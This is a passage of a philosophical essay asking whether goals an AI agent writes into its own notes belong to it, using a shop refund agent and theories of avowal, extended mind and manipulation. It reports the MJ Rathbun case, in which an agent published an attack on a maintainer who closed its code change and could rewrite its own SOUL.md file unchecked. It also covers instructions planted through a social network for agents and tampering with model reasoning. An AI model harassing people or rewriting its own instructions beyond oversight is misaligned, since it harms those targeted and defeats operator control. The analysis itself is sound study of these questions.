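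A person in therapy might become convinced, from their dreams and outbursts, that they believe their brother betrayed them. But when they consider what the brother did, they find no betrayal. They can report the belief but cannot avow it. It is theirs in the sense that it is in them and affects their behavior, but they do not endorse it.

By analogy, an agent avows the refund limit if it writes "I should keep refunds under 5%" because it has considered the shop's margins and customers and settled on that limit. It reports the limit if it writes the same sentence because its records show it has been working to that figure. The difference must therefore lie in how the agent arrived at the sentence.

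Critics have objected that this makes people's attitudes depend too much on reasoning. A father does not work out whether to love his daughter, and his love would hardly be more his own if he had. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran addresses a related question from two of the commentators, who ask what is wrong with being a spectator of one's own mind. Corbi (2007) argues that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between the two attitudes takes place within deliberation. For example, someone who has broken three resolutions to stop gambling might treat that record as a reason to hand over their bank card. They are studying themselves in order to decide what to do.

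Moran can reply that an attitude need not begin in deliberation, as long as reasons bear on it. Someone who is terrified of spiders but knows they are harmless must still admit that it is fair to ask whether there is anything to fear. This reply seems right for fear and for most goals. It is less convincing for love, because a person who could answer every question about their reasons for loving someone might seem to misunderstand love.

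If Moran is right, expressing a goal can help make it one's own, because people sometimes reach a decision by declaring it. But the words do not have to be original. Couples who repeat wedding vows from a prayer book are no less committed than those who write their own.

### What a compaction summary does

A summary could in principle articulate a goal, avow it or report it, but most summaries are best described as reports. The model learns the user's goals and constraints from the conversation. If the shop's margins doubled halfway through the day and nobody revised the limit, a good summary would still give the limit as "under 5%". The model would have written this whether or not it thought the limit sensible. The sentence reports what the team leader wanted, not the model's own attitude.

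A summary can articulate a goal that the conversation leaves vague. Suppose the team leader says, "Go easier on refunds, but don't be awful about it," and the summary turns this into "Offer a repair or replacement first, and refund promptly if the customer refuses." This articulates somebody else's motive well, but Taylor's claim is about self-interpretation. The summary does not change what the team leader wants, although the team leader might read it and say, "Yes, that's what I meant."

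When compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, the summary changes what the agent goes on to pursue. A person who describes their motive can compare the description with what they feel and decide that it isn't quite right. After compaction, the agent may have nothing left to compare the description with, so a poor one can become the goal without anyone accepting it. A prompt that asks the model to copy the user's words exactly avoids this problem, because it leaves the model little to put into its own words.

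Avowal is most plausible in the part of a summary that says what to do next. When the model writes "Next, check the courier's records before refunding any more kettles", it may be deciding what to do as it writes. So one summary can contain both reports of the user's constraints and something close to the agent's own decision.

To find out which it is, the shop could ask the agent to justify the line. An agent that cites the team leader's instruction is reporting, while one that explains why the courier's records would help sounds more like someone avowing a decision. But models can produce a plausible reason for text they never wrote, as Claude Opus 4.5 did for the lawn. Changing the facts would be a better test. If the shop switches to a reliable courier and the agent drops the plan, the agent's commitment depended on the reason it gave.

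### Otto's notebook

An avowal happens at a particular moment, but a stored note of it may last months longer. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) suggests how the note could be more than a record of that moment. It describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too.

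Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his behaviour in the way that a stored memory guides Inga's. They list four features of the case that support this:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents are relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
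3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Only the fourth condition is about the past, and Clark and Chalmers call its status as a criterion "arguable", because someone might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having consciously endorsed it. In a footnote, they consider either dropping every historical requirement or keeping some history as long as present features matter most. When Clark returned to the argument in a later essay, he listed only three conditions and left out past endorsement.

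Authorship isn't on either list. Otto could paste in a page from the museum's leaflet and meet all four conditions, provided he had read and accepted it. The conditions also give a surprising result for the shop's agent:

| Condition | Shop's system prompt | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly consulted | Yes, on every call | If the harness loads it or the agent opens it |
| Easily available | Yes | Usually |
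| Automatically accepted | Usually | Usually, though OpenAI's rules give it no authority |
| Endorsed in the past, and stored for that reason | No | If the agent agreed with what it wrote |

The system prompt meets the first three conditions better, so if those are enough, the shop's sentence is a better candidate for being part of the agent's mind. A defender of authorship therefore needs the fourth condition, the one Clark and Chalmers were least sure about.

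Even that condition may be too easy to meet. In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines Elsa, who is tired of her unpleasant beliefs and lets a demon choose new ones for her. She has endorsed the arrangement in advance but has never considered the particular beliefs. An agent that once approved its memory folder as a whole would be in a similar position toward every line that anyone later added.

Gertler also gives Otto a twin who has the same disease. The twins share a notebook, trust each other's entries and cannot tell who wrote which. If the notebook contains Otto's beliefs, it also contains his brother's, and the two share parts of their minds. Two agents that work from one memory folder are in much the same situation, so any goals stored there would belong to both. Gertler takes this as a reason to deny that stored information is strictly part of anyone's mind, and to count only the thoughts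 and desires a person is having at the moment. On that view, the refund note is not one of the agent's goals until the agent reads it. Clark and Chalmers, however, allow that one partner in a very close couple could store the other's beliefs.

### From an address to a goal

Clark and Chalmers say little about desires, but they suggest that a waiter's memory of a regular customer's favourite meals could count as "extended desire". Their conditions for extended belief do not apply to goals quite as easily as this example implies.

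The difficulty is that automatic endorsement suits facts better than goals. Otto can reasonably accept the museum's address from his notebook without question, because the museum is unlikely to have moved. But if he found the entry "Learn Portuguese", he would naturally wonder whether he still wants to. If he accepted every aim in the notebook as readily as he accepts addresses, he would look less like someone with firm goals than like someone who follows whatever is written there.

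A good reply is that people make resolutions in order to stop reconsidering. A runner who asks every morning whether running is worthwhile will often skip the run. For a goal, then, the condition should be that the agent accepts the entry by default but would reconsider it if something important changed. Some agents might meet this condition, but whether they do doesn't depend on who wrote the entry.

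Memories also change along with a person's mind, and this matters more for goals than for addresses. If Inga loses interest in modern art, her plan to see the exhibition will probably fade. The plan in Otto's notebook will stay the same even if he loses interest. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, argues that the notebook isn't a true equivalent of biological memory, because biological memory reconstructs and regulates what it stores. Clark had accepted that an entry doesn't change while stored, but thought that what counts is how it guides Otto once he retrieves it.

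That answer works well for an address. But one mark of owning a goal may be that the goal responds to the owner's other attitudes even when they aren't thinking about it. The refund note can't do this on its own, so it will still contain the 5% figure next month even if everything else the agent has stored by then suggests 8%.

### Leonard's handwriting

In Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* (2000), a man called Leonard cannot form new long-term memories. He hunts his wife's killer using notes, annotated Polaroids and, for the most important facts, tattoos. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark defends Leonard against a character who shouts that Leonard doesn't know anything. Clark thinks the notes and tattoos can add to Leonard's long-term beliefs if they are reliably available, easy to consult and automatically trusted.

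The end of the film casts doubt on the idea that Leonard's goals are his own because he wrote them down. A man called Teddy tells Leonard that Leonard has already killed the attacker and that Teddy has been using him since. Leonard would rather keep hunting. He writes on Teddy's photograph that he should not believe Teddy's lies, then records Teddy's licence plate number as a clue to the killer's identity, knowing he will soon forget why. Later he follows the clue and shoots Teddy.

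Leonard is the author of this goal in every way distinguished so far. He thought of making Teddy his target, decided to record the clue and wrote it himself. The later Leonard trusts the clue completely. But he wants to kill his wife's murderer, and he pursues Teddy only because he falsely believes Teddy is the murderer. If he knew how the clue got there, he would have no reason to follow it. The earlier Leonard has manipulated him much as a forger could have.

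Leonard's plan works only if its reader does not know the reason for it. One might defend the plan by saying that people are entitled to bind their later selves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But the ropes would have held even if someone had told Ulysses the reason for them at any point.

The fourth condition rules out the clue as one of Leonard's beliefs, because he never believed that the plate belonged to the killer. He endorsed writing the entry but not its content. Without that condition, the clue counts as something he believes, which may be right, since he certainly acts on it. But then text can meet the tests for being part of someone's mind while serving a purpose that this person would reject.

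Clark does discuss tampering by other people, in response to the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that notebooks, unlike brains, are in a shared space where others can sabotage them. He argues that this matters only if Otto normally needs to guard against it. If Otto becomes suspicious and starts to double-check the entries, the notebook stops being part of his mind. In Leonard's case the handwriting is genuine, so checking for forgery would not help. Similarly, the shop could use a tamper-proof log to prove that the agent wrote the refund note, but not that the agent meant it.

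### Memory or testimony?

When the shop's agent opens its note in a new session, it might be remembering a decision or taking the word of whoever wrote the note. Barnett examines the same question about beliefs in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* A detective studies the clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. The detective later tells the police chief this without going over the clues again. Years later, when the detective has forgotten all about the case, they find an old diary and read that Plum did it.

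The chief believes it was Plum because the detective says so, and whether this is reasonable depends on what the chief knows about the detective. When the detective spoke to the chief, the detective's own reasons were still the clues, even though the detective was not thinking about them. Barnett argues that the detective who reads the diary is in the chief's position. The old belief is gone, and the detective forms a new one because the diary says so.

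Tyler Burge, as Barnett reads him, sees memory and testimony as much more alike than Barnett does. On Burge's view, memory preserves whatever justification a belief began with, and a speaker can pass on justification to a listener in a similar way. Barnett accepts this for memory but rejects it for testimony, including testimony from oneself.

Barnett supports this with a case of two diary entries. Years ago, someone believed one thing for good reasons and another for bad reasons, and wrote both down. They have since forgotten everything, and today they read the two conclusions but not the reasons. It would be irrational to accept one entry and doubt the other, because the reader has no basis for preferring either. The good reasons behind the first entry no longer help justify believing it. This is so even though the reader alone is responsible for the bad entry.

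Something similar could happen to goals. Suppose the agent carefully reviews the shop's margins on Monday, decides on a 5% limit, and writes it down. On Tuesday, after one rude customer, it writes "I should refuse refunds without a receipt." The first line came from better judgment, but if the agent reads only these two lines next month, they will look equally sensible, and it will have no more reason to endorse one than the other.

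Some philosophers think all memory works like a diary, so people who recall a conclusion only learn what they seem to remember. Remembering a goal would then be no better than reading about it. Barnett objects that this would make people's reasons change from moment to moment with their attention. A detective who has concluded from the clues that Plum is guilty still believes it because of those clues while thinking about lunch. People can likewise keep a goal, and their reasons for it, while they sleep.

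During a session, the agent is closer to the detective who still has the clues, because the harness resends the context containing the difficult refund cases. Between sessions, the refund limit exists only in files.

The agent's note could still work like memory in one way. Barnett doubts that Otto's notebook is part of Otto's mind, but argues that if it is, it preserves his reasons as well as his beliefs. Suppose Otto wrote down the museum's address and which trusted friend gave it to him, but on the day he looks up only the address. If the notebook is part of his mind, he still believes the address is right because his friend told him. Claude Code's memory is similar, since its index loads without the longer files. If the agent is the model, harness and files together, it could keep to 5% because of a calculation in a file it hasn't opened today.

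If the agent is anything smaller, the note is testimony, and each new reader has to adopt the goal again. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop, then approaches the tables and finds that yesterday's resolution does not hold him back. He had hoped it would stop him as a locked door would. Moran returns to this example because the gambler is treating his own decision as evidence about what he will do. The resolution lasts only as long as he remains committed to it, and to stay committed he needs his reasons for giving up gambling, not a record that he once gave it up.

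The agent does have some reason to trust a note it wrote. The earlier instance dealt with the broken kettles and angry messages, and the same training shaped its judgment, so the new instance might well have reached the same conclusion. But the agent would have equal reason to trust a note from another copy of the model that had handled the same cases, and a team leader with ten years in the shop might deserve more trust than either. Whoever wrote the note, the agent still has to decide whether the 5% limit is worth keeping.

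## Can an assigned goal be an agent's own, and a self-written one not?

If the agent decides that the shop's refund limit is worth keeping, the limit may become the agent's own even though the shop wrote it. An agent may also choose every word of a limit it writes for itself and still not own that limit, if someone tricked it into writing it. Either case would be a counterexample to authorship as a criterion of ownership.

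### An order the agent agrees with

A lifeguard's contract includes a duty to rescue drowning swimmers, but most lifeguards would jump in without it, and would be offended if someone suggested they had done it because of the contract. An agent could have the same relation to a line in its system prompt. Suppose a shop adds the line "Tell customers with faulty goods about their legal rights." If the agent was already doing this, and would continue if the shop removed the line, the goal seems to be its own.

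A defender of authorship can reply that the lifeguard has two goals with the same content, one that originated with the lifeguard and one that came from the employer. That seems right, so a better counterexample is a goal that somebody would never have had without the assignment. Suppose a museum tells a junior curator to catalogue four thousand buttons. The curator has never thought about buttons before, but begins to see how much they reveal about trade and dress, and two years later spends weekends correcting other museums' labels. The museum thought of the goal and worded it, yet it would be hard to deny that the curator has made it their own.

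The refund limit could become the agent's own in the same way. The agent would not have come up with 5%, but it might work through the accounts, conclude that the limit keeps prices down for other customers, and suggest thicker packaging so that fewer kettles arrive broken. Because nobody asked for that suggestion, it is better evidence of ownership than another refusal would be. It isn't conclusive, because a model trained to be helpful might suggest ways to meet any target, including one it would criticise if asked.

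For the limit to be the agent's own, the reasons it would give on reflection also have to be among the reasons it acts on now. It isn't enough that the agent would endorse the limit if it thought about it, just as someone who would love chess if they tried it doesn't yet have the goal of playing chess.

### A note that somebody else arranged

Mele calls the philosopher with implanted values Beth. Suppose the morning after the brainwashing, Beth writes a resolution to spend twelve hours a day on philosophy. Nobody dictates it, she approves of it, and it fits everything else she now cares about. If Mele is right, the values behind it still aren't autonomous. On Frankfurt's account, the resolution could be her own, but it would be just as much her own if the brainwashers had left a typed copy on her desk and she had embraced it.

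Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) describes four versions of a case in which Professor Plum murders White for selfish reasons. In every version, Plum wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, and he would have responded to different reasons. Only the cause of his selfishness varies. In the first, neuroscientists steer his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they program him at the start of his life to weigh reasons selfishly. In the third, his household and community rigorously train him to do so. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything.

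Pereboom thinks Plum is not morally responsible when neuroscientists steer him. He finds no difference between one version and the next that would make Plum responsible, so he concludes that the ordinary man isn't responsible either. Michael McKenna starts instead with ordinary people, who seem responsible for what they do even if determinism is true. He argues that if the versions don't differ in any way that matters, Plum may be responsible even when neuroscientists steer him.

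They are arguing about blame, and Plum's selfishness could be his own even if he doesn't deserve blame for it. But a similar series of cases creates a problem for using authorship to decide whose goal something is. Suppose a kettle manufacturer wants fewer returns, and the shop's agent writes "I should refuse refunds on kettles after 14 days." In one version, the manufacturer altered the model's internal activity while it was reasoning, much as Lindsey did with the word "bread". In another, it gave the model extra training. In a third, it filled the web with plausible articles about customers who misuse kettles. In the last, nobody interfered, and the model's ordinary training led it to this view. In every version the agent did the reasoning, decided to write the note and chose the words. If the versions differ in whose goal the note records, we can't tell them apart by asking who wrote it.

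A defender of the authorship criterion could say that the agent isn't really the author when the manufacturer controls its reasoning. That is plausible, but it requires a way to tell which reasoning is the agent's own before deciding who the author is, and authorship was supposed to help answer that kind of question.

### The MJ Rathbun agent

In real cases, it can be hard to establish even who wrote what. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the request because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the code. The agent then published an 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh's character, first described in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent later posted an apology but left the attack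 online.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same harness as Summer Yue's agent. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent rereads at regular intervals. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), such files are revised by the agent, its subagents, its owner, or an attacker who plants instructions in something the agent reads.

About a week later, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh analysed the operator's account in a later post with the same title, reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said most of their messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They also shared the SOUL.md file. The lines most relevant to the attack follow, with the evidence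 about who wrote them.

| Line in SOUL.md | Who may have written it |
|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | Probably a person, judging by the spelling |
| "Have strong opinions" | Unknown; OpenClaw's standard file has "have opinions", so somebody strengthened it |
| "Don't stand down" | Unknown; the operator can't say when it appeared or changed |
| "Champion Free Speech", followed by support for the "1st ammendment" | The operator can't say when it appeared or changed; the spelling suggests a person |
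| "This file is yours to evolve" | Probably OpenClaw's developers, since the standard file also invites the agent to edit it |

The standard wording of the opinions line comes from *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), and Shambaugh made the inferences from spelling. None of this proves that the operator wrote any particular line. Many of the lines resemble a model's style, and the operator said they did very little to steer the agent, though they have a motive to play down their part. The file also contains an instruction to tell the user about any changes. If the agent followed it, the operator should have known about its edits.

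Some lines may have come from neither of them. The operator said the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that agents that join Moltbook fetch an instruction file from its server every 30 minutes and carry out the steps in it. So the agent could have taken "Don't stand down" from another agent's post, in which case it chose the line but didn't come up with it. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so even if the agent edited its file, the model that made the edit may not be the one that wrote the attack.

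Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, which suggests automation, although the operator could have sent it messages at any time in that stretch. In the scenario Shambaugh considered most likely, the operator supplied several lines of the file and the agent added or changed others. The file's edit history might show who wrote which lines, and Shambaugh had asked for it before the operator came forward.

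In a post about its configuration file, the agent said, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," and called the file the best summary of what it tries to be. The agent doesn't know whether it is the author and doesn't seem to mind, but its praise is close to endorsement in Frankfurt's sense. The praise is weak evidence of ownership because the file was presumably in the agent's context at the time.

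No line in SOUL.md mentions Shambaugh or recommends attacking anyone, and one line prohibits being an "asshole". If the operator's account is true, the agent itself came up with the goal of discrediting Shambaugh, so the authorship criterion would make that goal more the agent's own than anything in the file. Yet the agent apologised within three days and attacked nobody else. It seems to have been more attached to submitting code, which the operator had assigned and which it kept doing for days afterwards.

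### The operator's responsibility

The operator's responsibility doesn't depend on whose goal it was. When a dog bites a postman, the desire to bite is the dog's own, but the owner is still responsible for the bite. Here the operator gave an agent the means to publish, told it not to ask before responding, and left it running for six days after the attack without explaining why, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* points out. The operator is answerable for the instruction "Don't stand down" if they wrote it or, if the agent did, for letting it rewrite its own instructions without anyone checking.

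*No One to Blame* (2026) treats the case as an example of how accountability for AI can fail. For more than a week nobody could identify the operator, so the agent was the only visible actor. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent. Even the operator could not explain why the agent had written the attack. These facts make it much harder to hold someone accountable, but they do not make the operator less responsible. They also don't settle who owned the goal, since people often can't explain actions that were plainly their own.

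In a comment on responsibility that The Shamblog reproduces, the agent argued that its operator was unlike a boss, because a boss can correct or dismiss an employee whereas an agent can only work within the parameters it was given. That argument seems backwards, since setting the parameters gives an operator more control than most bosses have. The agent also attributed the operator's guidance to "MJ", its own name. Because it confused itself with its operator, it is a poor source on who wrote its goals.

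### Agents with no assignment

The attack on Shambaugh developed from a file of general instructions. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents as little instruction as possible, with a system prompt stating that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each agent ran for ten cycles and received its last response from one cycle as a private note to itself in the next. It could also save memories that lasted through the run and send messages to an operator, who gave only minimal replies.

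Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent devised an ant-colony algorithm in which simulated ants leave "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea and, because it couldn't run the program, found four bugs by reading through the code. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong, and redesigned the experiment. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced, and decided that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation.

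Three of the six models repeated a single pattern in all their runs. If each run fell into a pattern at the overall rate, regardless of model, three or more models would be this consistent only about 3% of the time. The low-randomness settings Szeider used may have contributed to this consistency, although Grok 4 ran at the lowest setting and still produced all three patterns. The prompt also gave the agents a partial assignment by describing them as "designed for continuous exploration", and the Gemini agent asked the operator about its purpose before it settled on a topic.

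These runs are still close to a best case for authorship. Nobody gave the o3 agent the goal of studying negative pheromones. It chose the topic, wrote the plan and saved it for later. Every model received the same prompt, so the differences between them must come largely from the models themselves. A model's unassigned choice therefore reveals something about that model.

But Szeider attributes the patterns to training. GPT-5 and o3 treat freedom as a project to manage, probably because their training favoured completing tasks and producing deliverables. On this explanation, the agent may have written its own plan, but the judgment it used to select the goal was a product of how its developers trained it.

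### Where judgment comes from

The usual reply is that human judgment has outside causes too. The button curator's patience came from genes, parents and perhaps teachers, and nobody thinks this makes the catalogue someone else's project. Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes the same point: "Everyone's character comes from somewhere." It expresses the hope that Claude's actions and attitudes can be "a coherent, rational, and endorsed expression of who Claude is". An assigned goal could meet that standard.

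The comparison with people can also support the opposite conclusion. Pereboom uses the same similarity between manipulated and ordinary people to argue that neither group is responsible. A defender of the reply therefore has to show both that everyone's character has causes and that training is enough like an upbringing.

Unlike most parents, developers design a character for a purpose. Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) describes a goddess, Diana, who assembles a zygote so that the man it grows into, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie has an ordinary life and deliberates like anyone else. Some readers feel that Diana's plan deprives him of freedom. Others can't see how he is worse off than a man with the same genes and the same life whom nobody planned. Developers are somewhere between Diana and ordinary parents, because they aim at general tendencies, such as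 finishing tasks, rather than particular acts. Presumably no one at OpenAI intended a model to invent negative pheromones.

A more troubling difference is that training can change the judgment a model would use to raise an objection. Teenagers can compare their parents' values with those of their friends and reject some of them, but a model has no such peers during training. Anthropic seems aware of the problem, since it acknowledges in the constitution that training shapes Claude's endorsement of the document and does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right.

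A model's first training differs from Beth's brainwashing, though, in that it doesn't override any earlier values. Mele's objection to bypassing a person's capacities applies better when a company retrains an assistant that already has settled values to have different ones.

Writing a goal down does not by itself give an agent a stronger claim to it, whether or not training prevents a model's judgment from being its own. If training does prevent this, the goals in the agent's notes are no more its own than those in the shop's system prompt. If it does not, the agent can use that judgment to endorse the shop's limit and so make the limit its own.

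A defender of authorship could make the weaker claim that the difference is one of degree. The system prompt reflects the shop's priorities, while a goal the model chose unprompted reflects tendencies it carries into every deployment. This distinction is reasonable but applies to very few notes. It doesn't apply to the refund note, because the shop had already supplied the goal.

### Four tests for the refund limit

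The shop could test for ownership more directly by deleting the limit, rewording it, asking the agent to justify it, or giving the agent an unfamiliar problem.

If the limit comes back after the shop deletes the note, the agent's commitment didn't depend on that note. But deleting everything can be difficult. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested the effect of restoring an agent's earlier self-description. Tallam began with a description of a careful agent that is open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one of a decisive agent that gives few caveats. The agent then received messages from users who wanted speed and confidence, and chose which of these interactions to store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the careful description but kept the memories.

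A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace dilemmas, such as whether to approve an odd-looking payment. On a scale from 1 to 7 for decisiveness, the original agent scored 2.0, the edited one 7.0, and the restored one 5.4. The share of the change that survived was

H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

so restoring the description undid only about a third of it. The restored agent also no longer matched its own description. The judge scored that match at 3.6, compared with 7.0 for the original agent.

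Tallam takes this as evidence that memory can preserve a change after someone has reversed its visible cause. That is probably true, but the experiment didn't include an agent that kept the careful description throughout while receiving the same messages from users. Such an agent might also have scored 5.4, because one of the messages explicitly asked it to remember that the team valued speed. The remaining decisiveness could therefore come from obedience to users rather than from the temporary self-description. Tallam also used a single model family and five tasks, and presents the result as preliminary.

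In the shop example, the test requires removing the limit from summaries, memory entries and logs of past refusals as well as from the note. The agent then can't recover the 5% figure, so the test works better for a general concern, such as not wasting the shop's money, than for a precise limit. The test can also give a false positive, because a goal can return without being the agent's own, as an unwilling addict's craving does.

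The shop could reword the note as "Fewer than one order in twenty should end in a refund." An agent that carries on as before is following the goal's content rather than its exact wording, but an agent that merely obeys the shop would also pass this test. A failure would be more informative, and would suggest that the agent is attached to a sentence more than to keeping refunds low.

There are exceptions. A poet who wants to finish a particular line may care about its exact words, so rewording the line would change the goal. New wording can also change how the agent understands the limit, for example by implying that customers are dishonest, and a resulting change in behaviour would not count against ownership.

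The shop could ask whether the agent thinks the 5% limit is fair, present the best case against it, and offer to change it. This measures endorsement, which matters in several of the philosophical accounts, but what a model says about itself can depend heavily on the text it has inherited. After the ten cycles, Szeider had each model take over the other models' histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (on a par with a mature human's). Grok 4 gave itself an average of 1.0 when it continued its own histories and 9.3 when it continued Claude Sonnet 4's. Similarly, the shop's agent may endorse the limit only because it has just read "I should keep refunds under 5% of orders."

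The test also fails in the other direction. Someone may be unable to defend their devotion to a struggling football club and still be just as devoted.

One test is to change the situation. Suppose a batch of kettles turns out to have dangerous wiring, and refunding them would push the month's refunds to 9%. An agent that keeps to the 5% limit because it wants the shop to treat people fairly and stay in business should pay the refunds and warn the shop, while an agent attached only to the figure would refuse. This test can show which reasons guide the agent, and an agent would struggle to pass it by repeating phrases from its note.

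This test is also the hardest to score. From outside, a sensible exception can look the same as giving the goal up, so the shop would need to see whether the agent returned to 5% after the recall. An agent can also apply a goal widely because it has misunderstood the goal. If "Don't stand down" contributed to the attack on Shambaugh, the agent did apply that line in a new situation, but it had mistaken a routine decision about code for intimidation.

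Four imaginary agents show what the tests can distinguish. The first keeps to the limit because the shop told it to. The second has a general reluctance to pay refunds, left over from training, and doesn't approve of that reluctance. The third has weighed the accounts against customers' interests and thinks the limit is fair. The fourth thinks the same, for the same reasons, but only because someone secretly implanted the values it used to judge the limit.

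| Test | Obeys the shop | Reluctant to refund | Thinks it fair | Has implanted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the goal return after deletion? | No | The reluctance does | If it can redo the reasoning | If it can redo the reasoning |
| Does it survive rewording? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the agent endorse it? | It endorses obeying | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it guide action in the recall? | It asks the shop | It resists paying | It pays and explains | It pays and explains |

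The tests distinguish real approval from obedience and reluctance, whether the limit is in the system prompt or in the agent's own note. They can't distinguish the last two agents, which differ only in how they acquired their values. Frankfurt would say no further test is needed, while Mele and Christman would want to know that history. The shop is unlikely to have it, because most of what shaped the agent's judgment happened in training, before the shop wrote anything.
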